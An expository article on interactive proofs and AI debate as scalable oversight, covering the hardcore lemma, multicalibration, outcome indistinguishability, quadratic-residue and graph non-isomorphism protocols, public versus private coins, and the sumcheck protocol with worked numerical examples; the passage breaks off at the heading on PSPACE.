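# Interactive proofs and debate as a way past the limits of bounded tests

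## What bounded tests miss, and what a prover could add

In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power decides whether a claim is true by questioning a much more powerful prover, whose answers it has no reason to trust. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985 in complexity theory, the field that studies how much computation a problem requires. Debate is a variant in which two provers, called debaters, argue for opposite answers before a judge. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems when people have to supervise work they cannot check unaided.

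Questioning a prover is worthwhile only where the weak party would do badly alone, and complexity theory describes precisely where that is. If every weak test sometimes gets a function wrong, there is a fixed set of inputs on which all of them, or at least all somewhat weaker tests, do about as well as guessing.

### The hardcore lemma

Each yes-or-no question in a collection is written as a string x of n bits, and f(x) is the right answer. A circuit is a fixed network of elementary logic gates that turns the bits of x into an answer, and its size is the number of gates. A bounded test is one that a circuit of limited size can carry out.

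Suppose that every circuit of size s gets at least a fraction δ of the questions wrong. Nothing so far forces the circuits to fail in the same place. As Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting*, point out, different circuits may err on different inputs. Russell Impagliazzo nevertheless proved in 1995 that the difficulty has a common location. Kumar (2025), in *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma*, states the version with the smallest loss in circuit size: there is a set H, containing a fraction of order δ of all inputs, such that

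Pr[C(x) = f(x)] ≤ 1/2 + ε for x drawn at random from H,

for every circuit C of size up to order s·ε²/log(1/δ). The set H is a hardcore set, and ε is the advantage over a coin flip that the lemma still allows. Thomas Holenstein raised the density of H to 2δ in 2005, at the price of a bound that covers only circuits of size up to order s·ε²/n.

For one circuit fixed in advance, it is trivial to make such a set by collecting all the inputs on which the circuit errs and adding an equal number on which it is right. The lemma is remarkable because a single H works against all the smaller circuits at once.

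Let δ be 5%, so that the best circuit of size s might answer 95% of the questions correctly. By Holenstein's bound, there is a set H containing 10% of all questions on which somewhat smaller circuits do no better than a coin, give or take ε. All the errors can fall in H, since a test that answers the other 90% perfectly and guesses on H scores 90% + 5% = 95%. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2024) uses the same arithmetic to explain why a density of 2δ, here 10%, is optimal. Every small circuit errs on at least a fraction 1/2 − ε of a hardcore set, so if the set has density ρ, the circuit's overall error is at least ρ(1/2 − ε). If some small circuit has an overall error of 5%, ρ cannot be much more than 10%. An accuracy of 95% may therefore mean that a test is slightly unreliable everywhere, or that it is nearly perfect on 90% of the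 questions and guesses on the rest.

One of the two proofs in Impagliazzo's paper, which *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026) attributes to Nisan, runs through a game, and it also makes clear why the lemma covers only smaller circuits. One player picks a distribution that spreads its weight over at least a fraction δ of the inputs. The other picks a small circuit and scores its advantage on that distribution. Suppose there were no hardcore distribution. Then the second player would always have a reply with advantage at least ε, and the min-max theorem of game theory would yield one random mixture of small circuits with an average advantage of at least ε against every permitted distribution. Call an input bad if a circuit drawn from this mixture gets it right with probability below 1/2 + ε. Bad inputs must make up less than a fraction δ of the total, because otherwise the first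 player could have spread the weight over them alone. Now draw on the order of n/ε² circuits from the mixture and let them vote. For some draw the majority is right on every input that is not bad. The voting circuit then errs on less than a fraction δ of the inputs, which contradicts the assumption about circuits of size s. (The game produces a distribution. To get a set, one keeps each input at random with a probability proportional to its weight.)

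The vote requires a much larger circuit than the ones it combines. With ε at 1% and δ at 5%, and ignoring constant factors, the bound that Kumar states shrinks the circuits by a factor of about 43,000. Guaranteeing a hardcore set for circuits of a million gates therefore requires f to be 5% hard for circuits of about 43 billion gates. A better proof could not improve this much, because Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues showed that the factor ε² is unavoidable for some functions and a wide range of sizes. Kumar gave a shorter argument that covers almost all the parameters of interest. He takes a random function of only the first k bits of the input, with 2^k slightly larger than s. Counting the possible circuits shows that, with high probability, none of size s comes close to computing the function. Yet on any distribution, some circuit of size on the order of s·ε² has advantage ε. The best dependence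 on δ is still open. When f is hard for judges of size s, the lemma thus guarantees a region where judges guess only for considerably smaller judges, and a judge of size s could retain an edge everywhere.

### Pieces on which the answers look like coin flips

The lemma assumes that f is hard on average. Casacuberta and colleagues dropped that assumption by using multicalibration, a tool from research on algorithmic fairness. A predictor assigns to each x a probability that the answer is yes. It is calibrated if these probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that about 70% of the inputs to which it assigns 70% have the answer yes. It is multicalibrated if this holds within each of many overlapping groups. A weaker property, multiaccuracy, requires only that the average prediction in each group match the fraction of yes answers there. In fairness research the groups are subpopulations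 of people, while in complexity theory each group is the set of inputs that some bounded test accepts.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved in 2018 that predictors of this kind always exist and need not be complicated. In the form that Casacuberta and colleagues use, the theorem concerns a class of tests and a tolerance ε. For any function f whatever, one can divide the inputs into about 1/ε pieces such that, in every piece P that is not too small and for every test t in the class,

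|E[t(x)·(f(x) − v)]| ≤ ε for x drawn at random from P,

where v is the share of yes answers in P. A circuit that calls tests from the class on the order of 1/ε² times can work out which piece an input belongs to. Once the piece is known, however, the tests have nearly nothing more to contribute. To them the answers in P look like independent tosses of a coin that comes up yes with probability v.

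Casacuberta and colleagues used this to derive a hardcore set inside each piece. Within a piece, the minority answer has share b, the smaller of v and 1 − v. The hardcore set comes from giving extra weight to the inputs with the minority answer until both answers are equally common. This weighted distribution has density 2b within the piece, and no test in the class does better on it than random guessing by more than about ε/b. If f is easy, almost all inputs in a typical piece have the same answer, so the hardcore sets are very small. If f is δ-hard, b must average at least δ over the pieces, since otherwise a circuit could find each input's piece, guess the majority answer and err on less than a δ fraction of inputs. The local sets together therefore reach Holenstein's density of 2δ. The proof from multiaccuracy reaches only density δ, but *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*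 (2025) notes that the 2δ proof needs f to be hard for a considerably larger class of circuits.

In one version of the 5% example, 80% of the questions fall in pieces where all the answers agree, and the other 20% form a single piece where three in four answers are yes. In that piece b is 25%, so the hardcore set fills half of it, which is again 10% of all questions. A judge that can compute the partition knows when a question falls in this piece and can say "yes, with probability 75%", but it cannot tell whether the question is in the hardcore set. If some test t in the class recognised that set, the expectation in the formula above would be 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.75) = −0.125, far outside a small tolerance.

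### Predictions that no test can refute

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, turned this situation into a general definition. Let an individual i have a real outcome o* of 0 or 1, and let a predictor p assign to i a probability p(i). Draw a simulated outcome õ by tossing a coin with that probability. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if, for every test A in the class,

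|Pr[A(i, o*; p) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε.

No test in the class can then tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones. In their simplest example, half the individuals are certain to have outcome 1 and the other half are certain to have outcome 0, but no efficient observer can tell the halves apart. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is wrong about every individual, yet no efficient test can refute it. A bounded judge is in the same position on a hardcore set.

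The definition has four levels, which differ in how much the test may see of the predictor. Dwork and colleagues describe them with a medical board that audits a program for predicting five-year survival:

| Level | What the board may see | Size of a predictor that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No access | patients and outcomes only | of order s/ε² |
| Sample access | also the prediction for the patient in question | of order s/ε² |
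| Oracle access | also the predictions for any other patients it asks about | s·q^O(1/ε²), with q queries per test |
| Code access | the full program | up to doubly exponential in a polynomial of 1/ε |

Here s is the size of the tests. No access corresponds to multiaccuracy and sample access to multicalibration. Even at the lower levels the predictor has to pay for what it achieves: Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, proved that there is no small predictor whose outcomes pass every polynomial-sized test. (A debate protocol of 2025 gives one of its two debaters the task of making predictions of this kind.)

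The jump in computation at the third level matters for the use of provers because it comes from weak tests checking answers they could not compute alone. To show that the jump is real, Dwork and colleagues arranged questions in a ladder f₁, f₂, …, fₘ of rising difficulty, in which the answers to several questions on one rung are enough to work out the answer to a question on the next. To check a prediction for a question on rung j, a weak test queries the predictor about rung j − 1, works out the correct answer from the replies and compares it with the outcome. The test only has to combine the replies, not compute fⱼ from scratch. A predictor that passes all such tests must be able to compute the top rung, and if counting cliques in graphs (groups of nodes in which every pair is joined) is as hard as it seems to be, no predictor of modest size can do that. This result depends on letting the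 test choose its queries after seeing the case. If it must make its queries beforehand and keep only a short summary of the replies, circuits of the same size that see only the prediction for that case can do as well.

A weak examiner with access to a strong source can thus overcome its own limits. But a predictor is a fixed function, so it always gives the same reply to the same query. A prover can adapt each reply to the verifier's earlier queries, so a verifier needs more protection than the medical board does.

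### Verifier, prover and the black box of human judgment

The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* describes the protection against false claims that complexity theory requires. A verifier and a prover exchange messages about an input x, and the full record of their messages is called the transcript. The verifier may toss coins and must run in time polynomial in the length of x. At the end, it accepts or rejects. Completeness requires that if the claim about x is true, some prover can get the verifier to accept with probability at least 2/3. Soundness requires that if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does. Repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict can make both error rates arbitrarily small.

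In the chapter's example, a woman named Marla claims she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. Arthur doubts it, so he pours the drinks into two unmarked cups in a random order fifty times, and she names them each time. She always succeeds if she can taste the difference, but if she can't, her chance of guessing right all fifty times is below one in 10¹⁵. Arthur doesn't need to taste the difference himself, but he does need randomness. If a verifier used none, a prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation beforehand, so interaction would prove nothing more than a written certificate can. Problems whose yes answers have short certificates of this kind make up the class NP.

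The definition puts no limit on the prover's computational power. This is useful for studying what interaction can achieve in principle, but much less useful if someone has to build the prover. *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldreich, 2018) surveys doubly efficient protocols, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in almost linear time. These protocols are still sound against cheating provers of any power.

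Claims about contracts, plans or essays pose another difficulty, because no formula defines the right answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Whether each passage does what it should is a matter of human judgment, and having experts read every passage of every draft would be too expensive. The paper models human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns 0 or 1 to each query. The debaters and the verifier can all query it. In practice, a person has to answer the verifier's queries, while a debater, which is a model, predicts from its training what a person would answer. The human labour required is therefore measured by the number of queries the verifier makes, and the goal is to find protocols in which this number stays constant however long the underlying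 reasoning is. The oracle also complicates the theory, because the best-known theorems on single-prover proofs can fail once the computation queries an arbitrary oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) starts from this obstacle.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt the two conditions to debate, where each answer has an advocate. The protocol specifies an honest debater A, who argues for yes, and an honest debater B, who argues for no. If the right answer is yes and A plays honestly, the verifier must accept with probability at least c > 1/2. If the right answer is no and B plays honestly, the verifier must accept with probability at most some bound below 1/2. Both conditions must hold against any opponent, even one with unlimited time.

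### Why the lemma does not bind a verifier with a prover

The hardcore lemma limits what a small circuit can compute from x. A verifier's verdict depends on both x and a transcript, which parties with far more computational power than the verifier wrote after seeing x. The final check may be tiny even though the whole computation from x to the verdict is enormous, and the lemma does not apply to circuits of that size.

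Suppose a judge is given a number N, the product of two large primes, and asked whether the smaller prime ends in the digit 3. As far as anyone knows, a judge with limited computing power and only N to work from can do little better than guess the more likely answer. If a prover sends the two primes, the judge can multiply them, check that both are prime and read off the digit. The judge then answers correctly with a circuit only slightly larger than before, and a "no" is as easy to prove as a "yes".

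Access to a stronger party is not enough by itself. If a prover only announced "yes" or "no" and the judge always believed it, the judge would be right whenever the prover was honest, but a dishonest prover could make the judge accept a false answer, so the protocol would not be sound. The primes are better evidence than a bare announcement because no false pair passes the check. A protocol has to achieve something similar for questions that have no short certificate.

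### The limit on the escape

A short derivation bounds how hard a set can be before provers, too, stop being useful. Let H be a hardcore set on which circuits of size up to t have advantage at most ε, with ε below 1/6. Suppose a debate protocol gives the right verdict on every x in H with probability at least 2/3 whenever the debater with the true answer plays honestly. Suppose also that the honest strategies A and B are circuits with at most S gates each, counted over all rounds, and that the verifier has V gates.

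We can build a new circuit that takes only x, runs A and B against each other, passes their transcript to a copy of the verifier and outputs the verdict. A has the true answer when it is yes, and B has it when it is no. Completeness covers the first case and soundness the second, whatever the other debater does, so the new circuit answers each x in H correctly with probability at least 2/3. Some fixed outcome of the coin tosses does at least as well on average over H, so we can build that outcome into the circuit and remove the randomness. The result is an ordinary circuit of size about 2S + V that is right on at least two thirds of H. If t is at least 2S + V, this contradicts the choice of H.

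So no debate whose honest debaters have size S can work on a set that is hardcore for circuits of about the combined size of the debaters and verifier. With a single prover, the circuit only has to simulate the honest prover for yes, so its size falls to about S + V. This is enough because soundness holds against every prover, including the honest one when it is made to argue for a false claim. If the parties consult human judgment, the simulating circuit must be able to query that judgment as a black box, and H has to be hardcore for circuits that can do so.

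*On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* gives a version of this argument for algorithms instead of circuits. If the honest prover runs in polynomial time, the problem is in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time, so a verifier allowed polynomial time could have solved it alone. A doubly efficient proof is useful because the verifier has only almost linear time, while the prover has, say, the cube of that.

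The questions on which feasible debaters might help are those that are hardcore for circuits of the judge's size V but not for circuits of size 2S + V. The 5% example gives a sense of how far apart these sizes are. There, f was 5% hard for circuits of 43 billion gates, which guaranteed a hardcore set for judges of a million gates. A protocol that decides f on all inputs needs about two dozen repetitions to bring its error below 5%, and simulating all of them together must take more than 43 billion gates. Simulating a single run therefore takes well over a billion gates, more than a thousand times the size of the judge. This is only a lower bound, and whether honest debaters of anything like that size exist depends on the problem. Obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can efficiently locate, are a reason to doubt it in some cases.

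The derivation also assumes that honest debaters compute their messages from x. A prover that produced N by multiplying two primes already knows the factors, and no small circuit that receives only N can imitate it. For such a prover S is tiny, yet the question about the last digit may still be hardcore for circuits vastly larger than prover and judge together. Only knowledge specific to the particular question creates this gap. Knowledge stored in a trained model's weights does not, because the weights are the same for every x and count towards S.

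## Quadratic residues: proving a difference the verifier cannot see

A prover who knows the factors of N can tell which numbers are squares modulo N and can convince a verifier of the answer without revealing the factors. The main protocols in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) deal with whether a number is a square modulo N.

### A question that is hard everywhere or nowhere

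Let N be the product of two different odd primes p and q, and let y be an integer that shares no prime factor with N. We call y a square modulo N, or a quadratic residue, if r² and y leave the same remainder when divided by N for some integer r. For example, 23 is a square modulo 77 because 10² = 100 = 77 + 23.

A number is a square modulo N exactly when it is a square modulo both p and q, so the question is easy to answer if you know the factors. The squares modulo 7 are 1, 2 and 4, and the squares modulo 11 are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The number 6 is on neither list, so it is not a square modulo 77. For a large prime p, raising y to the power (p − 1)/2 modulo p gives 1 if y is a square and −1 if it is not.

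A fast algorithm can partly test whether y is a square modulo N without knowing p and q. It computes the Jacobi symbol of y, which is the product of two signs, one for each prime. The sign is +1 if y is a square modulo that prime and −1 otherwise. If the product is −1, y is a square modulo only one of the primes, so it cannot be a square modulo N. If the product is +1, y is a square modulo both primes or neither, and the symbol does not show which. For example, of the 60 positive numbers below 77 that share no factor with it, 30 have symbol +1, and 15 of those are squares. Goldwasser and colleagues report that when the symbol is +1, nobody knows an efficient algorithm for deciding whether y is a square that is right significantly more than half the time. The best known method is to factor N first.

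The hardcore lemma guarantees a hard region somewhere among the inputs. For quadratic residues we can say much more, because multiplying y by a square never changes whether it is a square. If r is random, r²y is equally likely to be any of the squares when y is a square, and any of the non-squares with symbol +1 when y is one of those. Every question about N can therefore be converted into a random question about N with the same answer. Converting an arbitrary case of a problem into random cases of the same problem is called a random self-reduction.

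Suppose a circuit answers correctly for 51% of the numbers with symbol +1. Let a be how often it outputs "square" on random squares, and b how often it does so on random non-squares. Its accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2, so a − b is 2%. To decide whether a particular y is a square, we first estimate a by running the circuit on random squares, which anyone can produce. Then we run it on many numbers of the form r²y. If it outputs "square" more than one percentage point less often than before, we conclude that y is not a square. About 200,000 runs in total give the right answer with 99% probability for every y, including those the circuit itself gets wrong.

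On the order of 1/ε² runs turn an average advantage of ε into near certainty about each y. So if circuits of size s cannot decide every question about N, then circuits of size around s·ε² have an advantage below ε over the whole set, which means all of it is hardcore. This argument applies to a fixed N. It does not show which N are hard (one with a small prime factor is easy), and it is a conjecture that any are.

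Cryptographers had already used the conjecture. *Probabilistic Encryption*, by Goldwasser and Micali, describes a yes-or-no property for which anyone can produce examples of either kind. Only someone who holds a secret, called the trapdoor, can tell which kind an example is, and others with limited computing power can only guess. In the version with squares, the trapdoor is the factorisation of N. The recipient publishes N and a non-square y, and a sender encrypts the bit 0 as r² and the bit 1 as r²y, with a fresh random r each time.

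### The protocol for non-squares

The interactive proof uses the same two kinds of message, but now y itself is in dispute. A prover claims that y, which has symbol +1, is not a square modulo N. One round runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random r that has no factor in common with N, and secretly tosses a coin.
2. On tails it sends w = r², and on heads it sends w = r²y, both reduced modulo N.
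3. The prover replies whether w is a square.
4. The verifier passes the round if the reply was "square" after tails or "not a square" after heads. Otherwise it rejects the claim.

If N = 77, y = 6 and r = 10, the verifier sends 23 on tails and 61 on heads, since 10² = 77 + 23 and 23 × 6 = 77 + 61. A prover who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can check the remainders modulo 7 and 11. The remainders of 23 are 2 and 1, which are both squares, while those of 61 are 5 and 6, and neither is a square. The prover can therefore tell heads from tails, and because y is a non-square, it will do so in every round.

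When the claim is false, as with y = 15 (the square of 13 modulo 77), both kinds of message are random squares. If the verifier sends 23, it may have picked r = 10 and tossed tails, or picked r = 17 and tossed heads, because 17² × 15 also leaves the remainder 23. Exactly four values of r lead to 23 on tails and four on heads. The message therefore contains no information about the coin, and even a prover with unlimited computing power names it correctly only half the time. The probability that a false claim survives 20 rounds is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. Goldwasser and colleagues use as many rounds as N has binary digits and send all the messages in one batch.

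The verifier can check the replies even though it could not have worked them out from w alone. It made w itself, so it knows which reply an honest prover must give, just as Arthur knew which cup held the Coke. It still could not have settled the matter by studying its own messages, because it knows which of them contain the factor y but not whether those are non-squares, which is what it wants to find out.

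An honest prover needs only the factors of N to compute each reply in polynomial time. If a prover given only N and y were feasible to build, then by the simulation argument a feasible circuit could decide whether y is a quadratic residue modulo N without the prover.

A prover who knows p and q could instead send them, so the verifier could decide the question itself. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted to avoid this because the factors reveal far more than the answer about y. They call a proof zero-knowledge if a verifier who knew only that the claim is true could generate essentially everything it sees in the conversation on its own. A verifier that follows the rules above knows each correct reply in advance, so it learns only that the claim is true. But it could cheat by sending a number such as 42 in place of w and learn from the reply whether 42 is a square modulo N.

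The full protocol closes this gap by making the verifier show that it constructed w properly. Along with w, the verifier sends a list of pairs, each consisting of a fresh r² and a fresh r²y in random order. For each pair, the prover randomly asks the verifier either to reveal how it made both members or to give a square root of the product of w and one member. A verifier that could meet both requests for the same pair could already work out whether w is a square, so it would learn nothing new from the prover's reply. A verifier that could not meet both requests for any pair would fail on about half of them.

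### Proving that y is a square

The prover can prove the opposite claim, that y is a square, by sending a square root of y. For y = 15 the prover sends 13, and the verifier squares it to check. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version that keeps the root secret. The prover sends a random square u, and the verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for a square root of u or of uy. If y is not a square, u and uy cannot both be squares, so a cheating prover fails at least half the time.

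With N = 77 and y = 15, the prover might square 10 and send u = 23. If the verifier asks for a root of u, the answer is 10. If it asks for a root of uy, which is 37 modulo 77, the prover multiplies 10 by 13, a square root of y, and answers 53. Knowing one square root of y is enough to meet either request, so the prover does not need to factor N.

A prover who knows the factors of N can therefore prove, for every y with Jacobi symbol +1, whether y is a quadratic residue, which the verifier alone could only guess.

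### Graphs without a short certificate

The non-square protocol depends little on number theory. The verifier needs two sources of random messages that are identical if the claim is false and differ if it is true, and it asks the prover which source it used. *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, applies the same idea to graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the nodes of one turns it into the other. To test the claim that two graphs are not isomorphic, the verifier secretly picks one, shuffles the names of its nodes and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs are isomorphic, shuffled copies of the two look exactly alike, so the prover can only guess.

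A hexagon and two separate triangles both have six nodes with two neighbours each, so a test that only counts neighbours cannot tell them apart. A prover that checks whether the shuffled graph falls into two parts gets every round right. The verifier could do this check itself, but for large graphs nobody knows a polynomial-time test that always works.

A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the renaming of vertices that turns one into the other. Proving that they are not isomorphic is harder, because there is no known equivalent of the factors of N for the prover to send. Goldreich and colleagues point out that graph non-isomorphism is not known to be in NP, and that before their protocol nobody had an efficient way to prove that two graphs are not isomorphic.

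The graph example has weakened since then. In 2015 László Babai announced an algorithm that decides whether two graphs with n nodes are isomorphic in quasi-polynomial time, meaning at most exp((log n)^c) steps for some constant c. This grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. An honest prover can use Babai's algorithm to find its replies, so it no longer needs unlimited power, and a verifier with quasi-polynomial time needs no prover. As far as anyone knows, the protocol is still useful to a verifier limited to polynomial time. But shuffling a graph randomizes it less than multiplying by a random square randomizes a number. Shuffling relabels the nodes and keeps the graph's structure, so the existence of one hard pair of graphs does not imply that typical pairs are hard.

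### Telling two distributions apart

Sahai and Vadhan (2003), in *A Complete Problem for Statistical Zero Knowledge*, studied the general form of these protocols. Take two circuits, X₀ and X₁, that turn random bits into samples. The statistical difference between their output distributions is

Δ = ½ Σ |Pr[X₀ = z] − Pr[X₁ = z]|, summed over all possible samples z.

Δ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same sample. The problem is to decide whether Δ is large (say, at least 2/3) or small (say, at most 1/3), given that one of these holds. For squares, X₀ outputs r² and X₁ outputs r²y, so Δ is 1 if y is a non-square and 0 if it is a square. Similarly, for shuffled copies of two graphs, Δ is 1 if the graphs are not isomorphic and 0 if they are.

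To test a claim that the distributions are far apart, the verifier secretly picks one circuit, draws a sample and asks the prover which circuit it came from. The best guesser is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, which is at least 5/6 if Δ is at least 2/3, and at most 2/3 if Δ is at most 1/3. The verifier can therefore run 400 rounds and accept if more than three quarters of the replies are right. This gives the wrong verdict less than one time in a thousand.

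Two distributions can have no values in common and still look the same to the verifier. Goldwasser and colleagues call two distributions computationally indistinguishable if every circuit of polynomial size accepts samples from both with almost the same probability. This definition has the same form as outcome indistinguishability, but it compares any two distributions rather than real and simulated outcomes. Encryptions of 0 and encryptions of 1 under a secure scheme meet the condition, even though no ciphertext encrypts both. The same is true of r² and r²y when y is a non-square, provided that distinguishing squares from non-squares is as hard as it seems. A prover who repeatedly identifies which distribution a sample came from gives the verifier strong evidence of a difference that the verifier's own tests cannot detect.

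Sahai and Vadhan proved that the problem is complete for the class of problems with statistical zero-knowledge proofs, in which the verifier could simulate the conversation almost perfectly. This means that the problem belongs to the class and that every other problem in the class can be translated into it. Goldwasser and colleagues report a theorem by Lance Fortnow that the complement of any problem in the class has an interactive proof with a constant number of rounds, so closeness can be proved interactively too.

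But pairs with Δ between 1/3 and 2/3 get no guaranteed verdict. For arbitrary circuits there may also be no trapdoor, so an honest prover may need exponential time to identify the source of a sample. The class also seems to leave out the NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP. If one of them had a statistical zero-knowledge proof, the polynomial hierarchy (a tower of ever larger complexity classes built on NP) would collapse to one of its lower levels, which most complexity theorists do not expect.

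### What secrecy costs and saves

The non-square protocol uses private coins, because a prover that could see the verifier's coin could pass every round by choosing its reply to match. In the proof that y is a square, the verifier uses public coins, announcing each one after the prover has committed to u. László Babai independently defined public-coin interactive proofs, which he called Arthur–Merlin games.

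Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, showed that keeping the verifier's coin flips secret does not enlarge the set of provable claims. Any private-coin proof can be converted into a public-coin proof, and according to Goldreich and colleagues the conversion adds two messages. The prover now supports a claim about how many messages the verifier could have sent, instead of identifying which source the verifier used. With N = 77 and y = 6, the verifier's message can be any of 30 numbers, the 15 squares and the 15 non-squares with Jacobi symbol +1. With y = 15, it can only be one of the 15 squares. A prover can therefore show that y is a non-square by showing that the set of possible messages is large.

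To check the size, the verifier openly picks a random hash function, which here assigns each number one of 64 labels, and a random target label. The prover must produce a possible message with that label and an r that shows the message is possible. If the function comes from a family in which the labels of any two numbers are independent and evenly distributed, a suitable message exists with probability at least 35% when there are 30 candidates and at most 24% when there are 15. The verifier can tell the two cases apart by repeating the test many times. The prover gains nothing from seeing everything the verifier does, because it cannot add members to the set.

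Finding a message with the right label is much harder than recognising a square. When N is large, the set is enormous, and knowing p and q gives no obvious way to search it. Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, note that Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion increases the honest prover's running time by more than any polynomial factor. Vadhan (2000), in *On transformations of interactive proofs that preserve the prover's complexity*, proved that every conversion that uses the original prover and verifier only as black boxes has this drawback. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert.

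The honest prover in Vadhan's example was itself inefficient, so doubly efficient proofs might have avoided the problem. Arnon and Rothblum showed that they do not. Their counterexample closely resembles the statistical difference problem. Two circuits either have no outputs in common or have identical output distributions, and a third circuit serves as a trapdoor. Arnon and Rothblum also found conditions under which an efficient conversion exists. One is that the number of verifier coin sequences consistent with each partial transcript can be estimated efficiently. This holds, for example, if the verifier tosses so few coins that a prover can list all the outcomes.

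Private coins are therefore only a convenience when the prover has unlimited power, but a protocol for a prover that someone has to build may be feasible only with them. The negative results rule out only general-purpose conversions from private to public coins, so a particular problem can still have an efficient public-coin protocol. Sumcheck, which verifies claims about very large sums, uses public coins from the start.

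## Counting by sumcheck: the protocol behind IP = PSPACE

A logical formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments of true and false, far too many for a verifier to try. Sumcheck lets a single prover convince a polynomial-time verifier of the exact number of assignments that make the formula true. It takes 100 rounds, and all the verifier's coin tosses are public. Extending the protocol proves that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose yes answers a single prover can prove interactively to a polynomial-time verifier, and PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

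### Turning a formula into a polynomial

Arithmetisation replaces a logical formula with a polynomial that has the same values on inputs of 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The lecture notes *Lesson 12* (2022) give the rules: NOT a becomes 1 − a, a AND b becomes ab, and a OR b becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). For example, "(x₁ OR x₂) AND NOT x₃" becomes (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₃). This polynomial equals 1 on the three assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 on the other five, so its sum over all eight assignments is the number that satisfy the formula.

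Unlike the formula, the polynomial has values at points such as (10, 5, 7), where it equals 210. These values have no logical meaning, but the verifier needs them to catch a lie. The protocol does all its arithmetic modulo a prime q, so each variable has q possible values. Two different polynomials in one variable, both of degree at most d, agree on at most d of those values, because their difference has at most d roots. If q is much larger than d, a wrong polynomial therefore differs from the correct one at almost every value, and checking a single random value will probably expose the lie.

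### Sumcheck round by round

Let f be a polynomial in n variables with degree at most d in each. The prover claims that the values of f on all 2ⁿ inputs of 0s and 1s add up to H.

1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X). If the prover is honest, this is the sum of f(X, x₂, …, xₙ) over all 0/1 values of x₂, …, xₙ, with the first variable left open.
2. The verifier checks that g₁ has degree at most d and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H. It then announces a random number r₁ between 0 and q − 1.
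3. The prover now has to show that the sum of f(r₁, x₂, …, xₙ) over the remaining variables is g₁(r₁). The two parties treat x₂ in the same way, then x₃, and so on.
4. After n rounds there is nothing left to sum. The verifier computes f(r₁, …, rₙ) itself and accepts if the result equals gₙ(rₙ).

Take f = x₁x₂ + x₃ and q = 101. The true sum over the eight inputs is 6, because x₁x₂ contributes 2 and x₃ contributes 4. Suppose the prover claims 7. The true first polynomial is 2X + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, so sending it would expose the lie at once. The prover sends 3X + 2 instead, which gives 2 + 5 = 7. If the verifier's challenges are 10, 5 and 7, the conversation might continue like this:

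| Round | Prover's polynomial | True polynomial | Challenge | Prover's value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3X + 2 | 2X + 2 | 10 | 32 | 22 |
| 2 | 30X + 1 | 20X + 1 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 51X + 50 | X + 50 | 7 | 3 | 57 |

The prover passes the sum check in every round. In round 2 its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 31, which add up to the required 32. In round 3 they are 50 and 101, whose sum is 50 modulo 101. But with each answer the prover commits to another false claim, and the last one is about a single value of f, that f(10, 5, 7) = 3. The verifier computes f(10, 5, 7) = 50 + 7 = 57 and rejects.

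To get a false claim accepted, the prover needs a challenge at which its false polynomial agrees with the true one. From then on its claim is true, and it can answer honestly. At most d of the q possible challenges allow this in any round, so over n rounds the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most nd/q. In the example this bound is 3/101, or about 2.97%, and the best cheating strategy succeeds with probability 1 − (100/101)³, or about 2.94%.

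The verifier can toss its coins in public, but only after the prover has sent its polynomial. A prover that knew the first challenge would be 10 could send 87X + 61. Its values at 0 and 1 sum to 7 modulo 101, and its value at 10 is the true value, 22. The prover could then answer every later question honestly, and the verifier would accept the false claim.

Drawing the challenges from the whole range also matters. If the verifier chose only between 0 and 1, it would follow a random path to one of the eight original terms. The prover could confine its lie to one half of the sum in each round, and the verifier would reach the false term only one time in eight. With n variables, its chance of reaching that term would be 1 in 2ⁿ.

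Katz (2011) explains in *Notes on Complexity Theory* that a formula with m clauses, each joining three variables or their negations by OR, becomes a polynomial of degree at most 3m. For a formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses, the degree is at most 1,290. The prime q should exceed 2¹⁰⁰, since otherwise two different counts could be equal modulo q. If q is just above 2¹⁰⁰, the verifier accepts a false count with probability at most about 10⁻²⁵. The verifier reads 100 polynomials with at most 1,291 coefficients each and evaluates f once.

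### From counting to all of PSPACE

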